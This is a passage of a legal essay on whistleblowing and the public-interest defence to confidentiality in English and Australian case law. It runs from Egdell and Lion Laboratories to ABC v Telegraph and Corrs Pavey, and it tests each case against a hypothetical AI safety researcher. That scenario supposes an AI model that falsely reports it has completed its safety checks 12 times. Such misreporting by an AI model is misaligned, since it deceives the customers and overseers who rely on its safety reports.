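*Re a Company's Application* (1989) concerned a firm that gave financial advice and managed investments under the rules of FIMBRA, a body that regulated investment advisers. A former employee wanted to report alleged breaches of those rules to FIMBRA and alleged tax irregularities to the Inland Revenue. Mr Justice Scott was willing to stop him from telling the world at large, but not from telling either of these bodies.

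Scott did not try to find out whether the accusations were true. If the man had invented them out of malice, FIMBRA might decide not to investigate, or investigate and find nothing, and any trouble this caused the firm was part of being regulated. Scott also worried about the effect on other employees, many of whom would presumably keep quiet if they had to defend their information in court before a regulator could look at it.

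This test is much easier to meet than Goff's requirement of a credible allegation, mostly because the recipient is different. A regulator can check a story before anyone suffers much from it, whereas a newspaper's readers cannot. Parliament later set different conditions for different recipients in the Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998. Under Scott's approach, the hypothetical safety researcher would not have to prove that the false reports amounted to a danger before writing to a regulator.

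She would, however, have to choose the right authority. Scott had in mind information that the particular authority had the job of investigating, so the ruling helps her little if she writes to a body with no responsibility for what AI models report about themselves.

### The psychiatrist's report

In 1987 a psychiatrist, Egdell (sometimes spelled "Edgell" in the published transcript of the judgment), sent a patient's confidential information to the people detaining him. The patient, W, had shot seven people about ten years earlier, killing five, and had thrown home-made bombs from his car. Doctors diagnosed paranoid schizophrenia, and the court ordered his detention in hospital indefinitely. By 1987 the doctor in charge of him wanted to move him to a less secure unit as a step towards release, but the Home Secretary had refused. W's solicitors hired Egdell to write an independent report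 for a tribunal that could review the detention.

The report damaged W's case. W had described a long-standing habit of making and exploding bombs, which he called fireworks. Egdell thought the hospital had not properly explored this interest, and that it might point to a psychopathic disorder, not just an illness that medication had brought under control. W withdrew his application and told his solicitors not to show the report to anyone.

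Egdell, who did not know this, rang the tribunal to ask whether it had his report. When he learned that it did not, he rang the hospital's acting medical director, who suggested asking the solicitors for consent. They refused. Egdell then sent the hospital the whole report and pressed it to pass a copy to the Home Office, warning that he would otherwise send one himself. The hospital did so, and W sued Egdell for breach of confidence.

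W lost before Mr Justice Scott and again in the Court of Appeal (*W v. Egdell*, 1989). Nobody doubted that Egdell owed him a duty of confidence, or that selling the report to a newspaper would have broken it. Lord Justice Bingham added that Egdell could not have discussed the case in a learned article, in his memoirs or with friends unless he hid W's identity. The dispute was about whether the duty also barred disclosure to the hospital and the Home Office.

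Scott had treated W's interest in confidentiality as a private one, which public safety easily outweighed. The appeal judges thought this was a mistake, because the public also has an interest in professionals keeping confidences. W's barrister, Geoffrey Robertson, argued that this public interest should prevail unless the risk was real, immediate and serious, disclosure would substantially reduce it, the doctor revealed no more than he reasonably needed to, and the benefit outweighed the damage to confidentiality. Bingham did not adopt that list but dealt with most of its points.

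On immediacy, Robertson said that W was nowhere near release and that the Home Office would not approve even a transfer for about 18 months. Bingham replied that the transfer looked like only a matter of time, that later tests would not focus on the explosives, and that Egdell "had to act when he did or not at all". For Bingham, the harm could be some way off if the decisions that might lead to it were close. An AI employee could make the same argument about a model's release date.

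Robertson said that Egdell should have sent only the crucial paragraph and perhaps his opinion. Bingham disagreed because nobody can evaluate an expert's opinion without the facts behind it or judge a ten-page report from a short extract.

Bingham concluded that a psychiatrist in this position may take reasonable steps to explain his concern to "the responsible authorities" if he fears, on what the court considers sound professional judgment, that they may decide on inadequate information and put the public in real danger. The court makes the final judgment, so an honest belief that disclosure is necessary is not enough, though the court will give some weight to a professional's considered view.

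W's past crimes made the danger easy to believe, but Egdell's defence did not depend on any new wrongdoing by W. The case therefore supports the view in *Lion Laboratories* that danger can justify disclosure without misconduct, and it was decided after a trial, although on written evidence. Bingham also treated the doctor's duty as contractual, so the public interest limited a contract as well as an equitable duty. If a patient's confidence can give way, an employer's presumably can too. An AI employee would have more difficulty with the evidence. The judges knew that W had killed five people, whereas the hypothetical researcher has 12 false reports that have not yet hurt anyone.

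### Why Lion's secrets could go to the press

The police and the Jockey Club had no stake in protecting Francome. In *Lion Laboratories*, by contrast, the police and prosecutors relied on the suspect machine, and a Home Office minister had defended it, so a report to any of them would have gone to people whose own decisions were in question. Newspaper readers could also use the information, because a motorist who knew about the faults could contest a reading, whereas the *Mirror*'s readers could not have acted on the information about Francome.

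Whether readers need the secret also helps to explain *X v Y*, a case from the late 1980s that Koomen discusses. A newspaper had obtained hospital records showing that two general practitioners with AIDS were still working. Mr Justice Rose refused to let it publish the information, even without the doctors' names. He thought the public would lose very little, because people didn't need the records to debate whether such doctors should practise.

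Koomen doubts that Lion's former employees had to go to the press. She sees no reason why they could not have tried the police and then the Home Office. If both had failed to respond properly, that failure might itself have been a misdeed, and the old iniquity rule would then have allowed the employees to go further. She has a point, since Lion sued six days before the minister spoke, so the employees could not have known what he would say. But going to the police and the Home Office first would have taken time, while drivers were facing prosecution.

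### When no authority has power over the danger

FIMBRA could act against investment advisers, the Home Secretary could keep W in hospital, and the Jockey Club could discipline a jockey. There may be no equivalent body to act on a lawful risk, because a regulator can usually act only on breaches of the rules it enforces, and the company has broken none of them.

None of the four decisions deals with a case where no authority can act, but their reasoning gives an employee some support. Donaldson stopped the *Mirror* from publishing because telling an authority would have served the public equally well. If no authority can do anything, that objection to telling the public is much weaker.

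A later case involving the Jockey Club gives this some support. Roger Buffham, its former head of security, had given the BBC confidential documents for a *Panorama* programme about corruption in racing, and a final injunction forbade him to use them. Press Gazette's *Ex-employees, confidential information and contempt* (2002) explains that lawyers had generally believed that anyone who knew of an injunction and undermined its purpose could be in contempt of court. According to LCCSA's *Jockey Club v Roger Buffham* (2002), a summary by an association of London criminal lawyers, Mr Justice Gray held that the BBC could use the documents despite the order. One consideration was that effective action might be beyond the Jockey Club's scope. Eighteen years earlier, Donaldson had thought the Jockey Club a suitable recipient for the Francome tapes. The order against Buffham remained in place, however,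 so the ruling helps journalists more than their sources.

A judge might still expect the researcher to approach somebody who has no formal power. The Leader of the Opposition was on Donaldson's list even though he did not control MI5, because he could raise the matter in Parliament. By the same reasoning, a court could ask why she had not written to a minister, who could demand an explanation from the company or propose a law. It is unclear how long she would then have to wait for an answer. Egdell's case suggests that the timing of the decision she is trying to influence would matter a lot, since a letter read only after the model's release would be of little use.

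The amount she reveals would matter more as the audience grows. Bingham allowed the whole report to go to the hospital because the doctors there had to evaluate it. Donaldson would have kept the evidence about MI5 out of the newspapers because it could expose methods. Once customers know that the model sometimes falsely reports completing its safety checks, they can stop relying on those reports without seeing the technical details. Posting the internal documents online would therefore be hard to defend even if no regulator existed. A summary given to a journalist would be much easier to defend. But Goff's test requires the journalist to satisfy himself that the allegation is credible, so he may need to see some of the logs, and the researcher would then have to justify showing him more than he intends to print.

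## ABC v Telegraph: weighing a signed agreement

Egdell and the former employees of Lion all had contracts, but the judges who weighed the public interest in their cases do not seem to have given those contracts extra weight. Claimants have since argued that a signed confidentiality agreement should count for more than an unwritten duty of confidence. English courts have mostly dealt with that argument under the Human Rights Act 1998, which also changed how they weigh confidentiality against disclosure.

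The Act gave effect in domestic law to the European Convention on Human Rights, whose Article 10 protects the freedom to give and receive information. A state may restrict that freedom only where the law provides for it and the restriction is "necessary in a democratic society" for one of several purposes, including "preventing the disclosure of information received in confidence". The restriction must also be proportionate, meaning roughly that it goes no further than its purpose requires. Since the Act, a defendant must still justify breaking a confidence, but the court must also be able to justify an order that stops her from speaking.

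### A report with the figures removed

An early case under the Act arose from a political dispute about the London Underground. The government wanted private companies to maintain the tracks and other infrastructure under 30-year contracts, provided this was safe and gave value for money. Robert Kiley, the Mayor of London's transport commissioner, thought the plan fatally flawed and commissioned a report from the accountants Deloitte. Deloitte's team studied the companies' bids in a room at London Underground's headquarters, where visitors routinely signed a confidentiality undertaking. Their report strongly criticised the value-for-money calculations. On 18 July 2001 the Mayor, Ken Livingstone, announced that he would publish it at a two o'clock press conference. Just before the press conference, London Regional Transport, which ran the Underground through a subsidiary, obtained an interim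 injunction.

Kiley proposed to publish only a redacted version, without the bidders' names, the figures or 15 of the 16 appendices. London Regional Transport argued that the signed agreements required the court to forbid that too. Mr Justice Sullivan disagreed and lifted the injunction, and three Court of Appeal judges agreed with him in *London Regional Transport & Anor v Mayor Of London & Anor* (2001). Lord Justice Robert Walker said that nobody had shown him any authority for treating the breach of a contractual duty of confidence as more serious than other breaches. He pointed out that in *Lion Laboratories* the court had taken the same approach to the former employees, who had contracts, and the press, which did not.

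The redaction mattered a great deal because, Lord Justice Sedley thought, removing everything commercially sensitive left only "a bare contractual obligation of silence" to enforce, and this could not justify stifling public debate. Sullivan had also relied on facts that an employee may not be able to show. Deloitte, a reputable firm, had written the report, an elected mayor wanted to release it out of public duty, and much of the method was already public. Sullivan contrasted the case with those in which "moles" try to publish leaked documents, because Deloitte had written its own analysis. On that point, the hypothetical safety researcher would be in a stronger position if she disclosed a summary in her own words rather than the test logs.

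Sedley suggested that a judge, or anyone thinking of making a disclosure, should ask three things about a restriction:

- Does it meet "a recognised and pressing social need"?
- Does it negate the right, or restrict it more than necessary?
- Are the reasons for it logical?

If an order covering the logs and technical methods was enough to protect the company's real secrets, an order forbidding the researcher to say anything about her work would probably go further than necessary. An AI company might object that Sedley was dealing with a dispute between public bodies, which the Act binds directly. But he also thought that a court must itself respect Article 10 when deciding whether to grant an injunction, and that duty applies whoever the claimant is.

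London Regional Transport had relied on a narrower rule from a textbook, *Confidentiality* by Roger Toulson and Charles Phipps. *Confidentiality* argues that a contract creates no duty so far as the secret concerns "a serious risk of public harm", which need not involve iniquity, and silence would prevent a disclosure appropriate to preventing the harm. It rejects the broader rule that a judge should allow a breach of confidence whenever disclosure would serve the public better than secrecy. The claimant presumably liked the narrower rule because poor value for money is not that kind of harm, but the judges did not accept that the signed agreements had the effect it argued for. The narrower rule would still suit someone disclosing a lawful risk, since she would be alleging a serious risk of public harm.

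Earlier in 2001, Sir Andrew Morritt had made an order that treated recipients differently in *Imutran v Uncaged Campaigns*, a case described in Robert Walker's judgment. Campaigners against animal experiments had obtained a large number of confidential documents about a company's research into xenotransplantation, the transplanting of organs or tissue between species. Sir Andrew kept the injunction in force until trial but let the campaigners disclose material to the regulators.

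### The disloyal typist

Contracts still mattered after London Regional Transport lost its case. Five years later the Court of Appeal considered the journals Prince Charles wrote after his tours abroad. An employee in his private office, whose contract bound her to secrecy, copied eight of them. A friend of hers passed the copies to the *Mail on Sunday*, which she hoped would buy them. In November 2005 the newspaper published substantial extracts from his account of the handover of Hong Kong, including his description of the Chinese leadership as "appalling waxworks".

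In *HRH Prince of Wales v Associated Newspapers* (2006), the Court of Appeal upheld judgment for the Prince. The court accepted that the Human Rights Act had replaced the old search for exceptional circumstances with a test of proportionality, but it gave heavy weight to the public interest in people keeping confidences, including those of their employers. It held that a disclosure is justified only if breaching the duty is in the public interest, and that it is not enough for the information to be a matter of public interest. The judges gave the example of a disloyal typist who tries to sell a newspaper the Budget speech before the Chancellor delivers it. The speech is of great public interest, but the newspaper would still be wrong to buy and publish it.

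The example works partly because the public is about to hear the speech anyway. An AI company could therefore use it more easily against an employee who leaked test results a week before publication than against one who leaked results the company never intended to publish. The court also referred to information that it is "legitimate" for an employer to want to keep confidential, and a judge could ask whether it is legitimate to keep customers from learning that a product misreports its own safety checks.

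The judges thought it at least arguable that an express promise carries more weight than a duty with no agreement behind it, depending on the facts. This is hard to reconcile with what Robert Walker had said in the Underground case, but they made little attempt to resolve the difference and did not need to, because they thought the Prince would have won on privacy alone. His journals were personal papers and added very little to any public debate. Test logs are not private in that sense, so a company could rely only on confidentiality and contract.

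In 2017 the court applied the test in a purely commercial case. Brevan Howard, a hedge fund manager with over $15 billion under management, sent password-protected documents to 36 possible investors after telephoning each one to explain that the contents were confidential. Reuters learned some of the contents from sources it would not name, and told the company that it planned to publish. Mr Justice Popplewell granted an interim injunction. He accepted that there was a legitimate public debate about hedge funds, which manage money for pension schemes among others. But he thought there was a stronger public interest in firms being candid with investors, and that they would be less candid if their documents could end up in the press.

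Reuters appealed, arguing in part that the judge had quoted old law: Griffiths's remarks in *Lion Laboratories* about disclosures that are "vital in the public interest" and about how exceptional it would be to succeed without iniquity. In *Brevan Howard Asset Management LLP v Reuters Limited* (2017), the Court of Appeal dismissed the appeal. It read "vital" as meaning only that the matters in favour of publication must be significant enough to outweigh the duty of confidence. It also said that the importance of *Lion Laboratories* was to make clear that such matters "are not confined to the disclosure of iniquity".

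Anyone wanting to disclose a lawful risk therefore has Court of Appeal authority, from after the Human Rights Act, that the broader defence survives. The rest of the decision is less encouraging. Popplewell had thought it significant that publication would not correct a false impression, expose an improper practice or "even" demonstrate incompetence, so wrongdoing still helps a defendant even though she does not have to show it. The appeal judges gave Reuters no credit for behaving responsibly, and they accepted the point about candour as obvious despite Reuters' complaint that there was no evidence for it. An AI company could similarly argue that engineers will write down fewer safety problems if their notes might be leaked. That concern is real but limited, because a company needs to know about faults in its own product whether or not anyone leaks them.

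### The Arcadia settlements

Unlike these cases, *ABC v Telegraph* involved people who had taken money in return for silence. In July 2018 a journalist on *The Daily Telegraph* told a businessman that the paper was preparing an article about allegations against him. Five employees of two companies in his group had accused him of what the court called "discreditable conduct". According to 5RB's *ABC v Telegraph*, a summary from chambers whose barristers acted for both sides, three of them had used the companies' grievance procedures. Two of the three went to an employment tribunal when the companies did not uphold their complaints, and a fourth employee went to a tribunal without using the procedures. All five had independent legal advice, settled for substantial payments and signed agreements that bound both sides to keep the complaints confidential.

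The claimants, whom the court called ABC, DEF and GHI, asked for an interim injunction. Mr Justice Haddon-Cave refused, and in October 2018 the Court of Appeal reversed him. It agreed with him about the importance of a free press and about public concern over misbehaviour at work and the gagging of victims. But it thought that he had left out the considerations on the other side:

- NDAs have a legitimate role in settling disputes, particularly in employment.
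- Nobody had produced evidence that the claimants had obtained the agreements by bullying, harassment or undue pressure.
- Employees may themselves want confidentiality, and two of the five supported the injunction.
- Publication might do the companies immediate and irreversible harm if customers reacted badly.

The court also took into account that some of the allegations were disputed. The companies had rejected some of them in detail, and because of the settlements, no tribunal would decide whether the most serious were true. The claimants could not easily answer the allegations in public, because the agreements bound them too. The court concluded that the claimants were likely enough to defeat the public-interest defence at trial, and it ordered an early trial. Until then, the newspaper could not publish the individual incidents or the negotiation and terms of the settlements.

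According to a commentary by a solicitor at the law firm Carter-Ruck on Inforrm, a media law blog, the agreements carried weight because the employees had apparently signed them freely, with legal advice, and could still report wrongdoing to the police. The court also drew on *Mionis v Democratic Press*, a 2017 case about a settled libel claim, in which the judges had described the enforcement of contracts as itself a rule of public policy of considerable importance. The agreements therefore mattered mainly because of how and why the parties had made them.

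In *Gartside*, Vice-Chancellor Wood worried that two people might make a binding bargain to hide a wrong. The Arcadia agreements come uncomfortably close to that, since the newspaper said that many of the allegations amounted to crimes. The court's answer seems to be that the bargain did not hide the wrong from everyone. One of the agreements, printed in part in the High Court's *Arcadia & ors v Telegraph* (2019), let the employee report crimes to the police and misconduct to regulators. It also let them make a protected disclosure, which is one that a whistleblowing statute shields because of its content, its recipient and the worker's belief. Section 43J of the Employment Rights Act 1996 would have prevented the agreement from forbidding this anyway. But the employee also had to promise that they knew of nothing that would lead them to make such a report, and they could not talk to journalists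 at all.

The injunction lasted about three months. On 24 October the *Telegraph* ran a front-page story about a businessman it could not name. The next day Lord Hain, relying on the immunity that covers speeches in Parliament, told the House of Lords that the man was Sir Philip Green, whose Arcadia group owned Topshop. The claimants continued the case until the following January, then asked permission to drop it a week before the trial. Green said the truth was entirely different from what people now believed about him, and that the lawsuit had become pointless.

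The newspaper argued that the claimants had dropped the case because they knew they would lose. Mr Justice Warby, who as a barrister had argued the *Mail on Sunday*'s side of the Prince of Wales case, rejected this. He pointed out that there had been no trial, and that the *Telegraph* might have proved its facts and still lost because of the public interest in upholding agreements that settle litigation. *ABC v Telegraph* therefore shows what three senior judges thought likely on limited evidence, but nobody knows how a trial would have ended. Inforrm's *Law and Media Round Up 11 February 2019* (2019) records that the newspaper published the allegations as soon as the injunction lapsed, and that the claimants reportedly faced a legal bill of £3 million.

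It was less clear that the five employees were safe. The *Telegraph* wanted the court to let the claimants drop the case only on terms that would protect its sources from being sued, but Warby refused. Under the agreement he quoted, an employee who broke any term had to repay the main compensation sum and any monthly payments as a debt, and pay the employer's legal costs. He thought this clause was quite possibly enforceable, since nobody had established otherwise. A newspaper may therefore be free to publish a story while its source still has to repay a large sum.

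The researcher signed her NDA when she took the job, presumably without legal advice, and it did not settle any dispute. Most of the particular reasons for giving weight to the Arcadia agreements therefore do not apply to her, which leaves the general public interest in employees keeping their employers' confidences. The people at risk in her case are customers who rely on the model's safety reports, and they have not agreed to anything, whereas the Arcadia employees had chosen to settle complaints about how someone had treated them, and four of the five did not want the information published. The company's case would be a good deal stronger if the researcher later left after a dispute and signed a settlement with legal advice and in return for payment.

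An exception that lets an employee report crimes and regulatory breaches is also less useful to her than it was to the Arcadia employees, because her company has committed neither. If her agreement allows nothing else, a court could not reassure itself that she has another way to report the risk. This seems to me the best argument for treating *ABC* as a weak guide to cases about lawful risks, though no English court has yet had to consider it.

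### Copying the documents

A researcher who wants to be believed will probably want copies of the logs, and the recent cases differ on this point. *Brake v Guy* (2021) arose from a dispute over a farm in south-west England that had been a wedding venue. Its former owners went bankrupt, stayed on as employees of the new business and lost their jobs in 2018. They said that the new owner's side had then accessed their private emails unlawfully. The defendants said that they had found the emails lawfully, that the emails were evidence of wrongdoing against creditors and insolvency officials, and that they wanted to tell those creditors and officials.

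The former owners argued that the public-interest defence is open only to someone who received the information lawfully. Judge Paul Matthews found no support for that in principle or in the cases, according to the law firm Wiggin's summary, *High Court rules that public interest defence is, in principle, available*. He thought it mattered more whether the public interest in disclosure, to a regulator or more widely to the media, was strong enough. He was deciding a preliminary point of law, so he did not say whether the defence would succeed. He also held that the same facts could support a defence to a claim for misuse of private information (Mark and Sainter, 2021, *'Brake-ing' news*).

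*Payone v Logo* (2024) looks much harsher. Jerry Kofi Logo, an account manager at Payone, sent about 150 emails from his work account to his personal ones, secretly recorded colleagues, and later used the material in an employment tribunal. He described himself as a whistleblower. Mr Justice Saini granted a final injunction against further use of the documents. A Littleton Chambers article quotes his remark that courts will not approve of employees "helping themselves to, or retaining, their employer's documents" for future litigation, regulatory issues, protected disclosures or even legal advice.

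Saini introduced that remark with the words "in any event". The main dispute was whether the documents had stopped being confidential once Logo put them before the tribunal, and Saini held that they remained confidential except where the tribunal's published judgment referred to them. So the remark was probably not essential to the result. It is still a clear warning, and he described the principle as well established.

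The two decisions can be reconciled if the defence protects the disclosure of information but gives no general permission to collect documents. *Lion Laboratories* fits this reading fairly well, because the Court of Appeal let the newspaper publish what the memoranda said without deciding that the employees had been entitled to take them. On this reading, the researcher could tell a regulator what she saw and where the logs are, and the regulator could then ask for them. That works only if the regulator has power to demand the logs, which it may not have when the risk is lawful. She would then have to choose between making an allegation without evidence, which may not meet Lord Goff's requirement of credibility, and copying files that her employer can sue her for taking.

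A company that goes to court over copied documents can still overreach. In 2025 Sinclair Pharmaceuticals, a medical aesthetics business, was defending a tribunal claim by Burrell, a solicitor it had dismissed, citing redundancy. Her husband, Perry, received an envelope of company documents, which Burrell did not read. Her lawyers told the company about the documents and sent them to the tribunal in a sealed envelope, which the judge decided not to open. The company then obtained an injunction at a hearing that neither Burrell nor Perry attended.

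*High Court hands down judgment in the case of Sinclair Pharmaceuticals Limited* (2025), by Old Square Chambers, which represented the couple, reports that the High Court set the injunction aside. Rory Dunlop, the deputy judge, found no good reason for a hearing without notice and thought the company had given a one-sided account of the facts. He also held that the tribunal was better placed to decide whether the iniquity rule applied. The company had spent £260,000 on the High Court case within two weeks, and he saw a real risk that such litigation could crush the defendants and press Burrell into giving up a claim that might be good. In October 2025 Lady Justice Elizabeth Laing refused permission to appeal.

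The ruling gives an employee some protection against being outspent, but it depended on a tribunal claim that was already under way. An employee who still has her job and wants to warn the public has no such claim, so the High Court would have to decide the matter itself.

### Does the Trade Secrets Directive cover a lawful danger?

The statutory protection of trade secrets came from a 2016 European Union directive, which has its own exception for whistleblowers. Article 5(b) requires courts to dismiss a claim if the defendant disclosed the secret to reveal "misconduct, wrongdoing or illegal activity" and acted to protect the general public interest.

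Because the phrase lists illegal activity separately, misconduct and wrongdoing must include some conduct that breaks no law. The laundry's misleading circular would probably qualify. So might an AI company's assurance that its model's safety reports are reliable, if the company knew about the 12 false ones. But each of the three terms implies that somebody has behaved badly. Megarry's impending chemical disaster, for which nobody is to blame, falls outside the natural meaning of all three, and so does a risk that a company has studied carefully and lawfully decided to accept. The proviso also makes the defendant's purpose matter, whereas Stephenson in *Lion Laboratories* thought the press might publish regardless of the source's motive.

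Other exceptions in Article 5 could cover such a case. One protects freedom of expression and information, and another protects any legitimate interest that EU or national law recognises. An employee could rely on the second exception in a member state whose courts accept something like the *Lion Laboratories* defence, but elsewhere she would have to rely mainly on freedom of expression.

The narrow wording of Article 5(b) makes little difference in the United Kingdom. The 2018 regulations did not copy Article 5, but they tie unlawful disclosure to breach of confidence. A good public-interest defence to breach of confidence therefore also defeats the trade secrets claim, and that defence does not require misconduct.

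## Corrs Pavey: Australia's narrower rule and other Commonwealth courts

Australian courts still require wrongdoing, which the English Court of Appeal stopped requiring in *Lion Laboratories*. Both English and Australian courts start from the statement in *Gartside* that there is "no confidence as to the disclosure of iniquity", but the Federal Court of Australia has refused to derive a general public-interest defence from it. Justice Gummow was the judge most responsible for this, beginning with his dissent in a dispute over a patented drug.

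### The naproxen documents

Corrs Pavey Whiting & Byrne, a firm of solicitors, acted for the owner of the Australian patent on the drug naproxen. The owner alleged that Alphapharm was importing naproxen in breach of the patent. The solicitors asked customs for the import documents under the Freedom of Information Act 1982. The Collector of Customs refused because customs had received the documents in confidence.

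Glover, in *The Scope of the Public Interest Defence*, records that two of the three appeal judges sided with the Collector in 1987. They did not need to decide whether anyone could have sued over the release of the documents. Gummow thought the Act protected a document only if someone could sue over its release, so he had to decide whether Alphapharm would have had a good claim.

The solicitors relied on Lord Denning's cases, including *Fraser v Evans* and *Woodward v Hutchins*. Gummow called the defence in those cases "picturesque but somewhat imprecise" and went back to *Gartside* itself, which was difficult because the published reports of the judgment differ. He did not think *Gartside* could support the defence Lord Denning had built on it. On one reading, the judge had only refused to imply into a clerk's contract a promise to hide his employer's bad faith towards its customers. On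 another, the employer had come to equity with "unclean hands", meaning that its own misconduct in the matter disqualified it from equity's help, regardless of what the clerk owed it.

If *Gartside* did contain a more general principle, Gummow held, it went no further than this. Information lacks the quality of confidence if two things are true:

- its subject is the existence, or real likelihood, of a "crime, civil wrong or serious misdeed of public importance";
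- the owner is relying on confidence to keep it from someone with "a real and direct interest in redressing" the wrong.

The patent owner plainly had such an interest, and Gummow evidently thought that patent infringement could be the right kind of civil wrong. In his view, the tribunal that first reviewed the Collector's refusal made a mistake of law by not considering the point.

English judges had considered the recipient when weighing the public interest, as Donaldson did with the jockey's tapes. Gummow made the recipient part of the test for whether the information was confidential at all. Koomen sees a difficulty with this, because the same document would be confidential in a journalist's hands but not in a victim's. She also notes that elsewhere in the judgment Gummow wrote as though information about wrongdoing lacked confidentiality, in which case it would not matter who received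 it or what they paid. Later judges have kept the requirement of a real and direct interest, so in practice the reading in which the recipient matters has prevailed.

A lawful risk does not fit easily within the first half of the principle. "Serious misdeed" presumably covers some disgraceful conduct that breaks no law, since otherwise it would add nothing to crimes and civil wrongs. But, like the whistleblower exception in the Trade Secrets Directive, it would probably not cover a danger that a company had studied and decided to accept.

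### "Judicial idiosyncrasy"

Gummow returned to the subject in 1990, in a claim by the drug company Smith Kline & French against the head of the federal health department. The drug was cimetidine, sold as Tagamet, according to a later High Court of Australia ruling in the litigation, *Smith Kline & French Laboratories (Australia) Ltd & Ors v. The Secretary*. A competitor wanted to import a very similar product, and the head of the department could relax the import controls. Smith Kline had given the department information to win approval for a new product. It said that part of this information was confidential and that the department could use that part only to decide the application.

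Gummow found that the department neither knew nor ought to have known of any such limit, so Smith Kline had not established a duty of confidence. That was enough to decide the point, but he also criticised the English defence. He thought it was not "so much a rule of law as an invitation to judicial idiosyncrasy", because judges decided each case by asking whether, on the whole, it was better to respect the confidence or override it. Gummow adopted the phrase from a barrister, as Koomen points out. He also thought the appeal judges' reasoning in *W v Egdell* was a "curious melange" of ideas from contract, contempt of court and other subjects.

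He proposed instead that judges should ask what good conscience demanded of the particular defendant. He also concluded that private claimants do not have to prove that a disclosure will harm them, a question Megarry had left open in *Coco*. The beneficiary of a trust can likewise stop a breach of trust without proving a loss. An employer suing on this basis could therefore obtain an order against a leak that would do it no harm.

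The case in which Gummow made the charge of idiosyncrasy has been cited in England. The case note *SK and F v Department of Community Services* lists, among the judgments citing the case, one from December 2005 in a dispute over a book about a claimant's private life. Glover agrees with Gummow and thinks a narrow rule would spare judges from resorting to their own social and political values. But he would have them ask whether disclosure would offend "good conscience and morality", and it is not obvious that judges would agree about that more often than about the public interest.

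The best evidence for the charge is *Spycatcher*, because courts in London and Sydney disagreed about whether the same book deserved the defence.

### Two other Australian answers

The British government had sued in New South Wales to stop Heinemann from publishing Peter Wright's book there. In 1987 the state's Court of Appeal ruled against the government. Its president, Justice Kirby, was in the majority and accepted the English defence in full. He followed Lord Denning's remark in *Fraser v Evans* and adopted Megarry's condition that the matter must be of "serious concern and benefit to the public".

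Kirby had a practical reason for preferring the broader rule. Only part of *Spycatcher* described wrongdoing, and some of that was Wright's own, which he could hardly use as an excuse for publishing. An iniquity rule would therefore have required the court to go through the book passage by passage. A general public-interest defence allowed Kirby to consider what Australians would gain from the book. He thought they would gain a great deal, because their own security service needed to guard against similar treason and error.

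A year later, the House of Lords refused the government its ban but did not think the public interest would have justified Wright's disclosures if they had still been secret. Koomen treats the difference as support for Gummow's charge. But she concedes that the Australian judges were considering the Australian public, which weakens her point quite a lot. A British spy's account of British failures could well have benefited Australians more than it harmed them, while most of the harm fell on Britain.

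Kirby was also relying on Lord Denning's dissent in *Schering Chemicals v Falkman* (1981). Denning had said that only a "pressing social need" could justify restraining the press over a breach of confidence. The other judges had stopped a television documentary about a drug with serious side effects, because the manufacturer had already withdrawn the drug and nobody still needed protection from it. A 1984 decision of Kirby's own court was also against him. When the carmaker General Motors-Holden's sued a newspaper publisher over commercially sensitive information, two of the three judges refused to weigh confidentiality against the public's right to know unless there was iniquity.

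An earlier Australian remark would help someone disclosing a lawful danger more than anything Kirby said. Glover reports that in 1980 Justice Mason, of the country's highest court, described the defence as permitting publication "so as to protect the community from destruction, damage or harm". This description does not mention wrongdoing. However, the case concerned a book of government papers on defence and foreign policy, and nobody was trying to warn the public of a danger.

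Justice Powell, who heard the *Spycatcher* case before it went to the Court of Appeal, took a middle position. He thought that a judge should weigh the public interest in a private secret only after finding some iniquity. Allegations of treason should normally go to the authorities, he said, but here the government had failed to act and might have been misled by the service that the Soviets were said to have penetrated. He would therefore have let Wright tell the public about the allegations, but not about MI5's general operations.

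In 1991 Powell relaxed the first step. The newspaper publisher John Fairfax & Sons wanted to publish letters from solicitors to their client, the bank Westpac. The letters referred to possible misconduct, negligence and mismanagement at a Westpac subsidiary, whose borrowers said they had lost large sums. In *Westpac v John Fairfax*, Powell said the iniquity rule had become part of a wider one, under which a judge could allow publication if there had been "some impropriety" that ought to be exposed. The judge would then balance the public interest in secrecy against the public interest in receiving the information.

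Koomen finds nothing in the judgment to suggest that "impropriety" covers a company that has done no wrong, although impropriety sounds easier to establish than iniquity and a lawyer could rely on the word when a company has behaved badly within the law. Powell also kept the injunction in force. He thought that a judge could "rarely, if at all" carry out the balancing exercise before trial, when much of the evidence is missing, and he stressed that the order left people free to discuss the bank's conduct without the letters.

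Glover argues that this two-step approach amounts to the broad defence, because a judge who finds iniquity and then weighs it will always allow disclosure. The *Westpac* order fits poorly with his argument, because a newspaper that must wait until trial before a court weighs the public interest is in a much worse position than the *Daily Express* was in 1984.

### Promises to hide a crime

These judges were mostly discussing equity. The leading Australian case on contracts arose from a training exercise in which members of the Australian Secret Intelligence Service staged a mock hostage rescue at the Sheraton Hotel in Melbourne. The Victorian police believed the participants had committed offences and asked for their names. The federal government was prepared to hand the names over, and the participants sued to stop it because it had promised in their contracts to keep their identities secret.

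In *A v Hayden* (1984), six of the seven judges refused an injunction. Mason held that, subject to minor qualification, a contract is illegal if it has any tendency, however slight, to affect the administration of justice. He said that the criminal law could not depend on "the willingness of the citizen to make a profit out of his silence". It made no difference whether the parties signed before or after the offence.

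Vice-Chancellor Wood had worried about this kind of bargain, and *A v Hayden* supports his concern more strongly than *Gartside* did, because its rule applies to an express written promise. But the rule applies only to protect the justice system. Chief Justice Gibbs, who thought there was no basis for believing that anyone had committed an offence, said that a police request was not enough without reasonable grounds to believe that the person the police wanted named was implicated in a crime.

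The judges also disagreed about minor offences. Gibbs, Wilson and Dawson thought a court might still enforce secrecy if the breach of the criminal law was trivial. Justice Murphy thought the government should decide whether an offence was worth revealing, and that judges should not stop it.

Gibbs was partly responding to *Allied Mills Industries v Trade Practices Commission* (1981). In that case, Justice Sheppard had held that iniquity could include a breach of legislation as well as ordinary crime, and that the public interest in revealing iniquity "to the appropriate authority or perhaps the press" would always outweigh the interest in secrecy. Sheppard accepted that deciding which breaches counted involved a value judgement, but said it was not a subjective one because a judge would ask what the legislation was meant to achieve. Gibbs thought "always" went too far unless iniquity meant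 serious crime.

A year earlier, a New South Wales judge had been much less willing to help the same regulator. The oil company Castrol had given the Trade Practices Commission documents so that it could check some proposed advertisements, and the Commission then wanted to use them to prosecute Castrol. The case note *Castrol Australia Pty Ltd v EmTech Associates Pty Ltd* records that Justice Rath refused to allow this, partly because there was no evidence at that stage that Castrol had broken the relevant section of the Act. He added that even evidence of an offence would not necessarily have excused the breach of confidence. Some of the difference may be because Castrol had volunteered its documents for one purpose. But the two judges, both applying an iniquity rule to regulatory breaches, still disagreed about whether proof of a breach would settle the matter, and Gummow's complaint about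 the English balance could fairly be made about them.

### The rule since 2020

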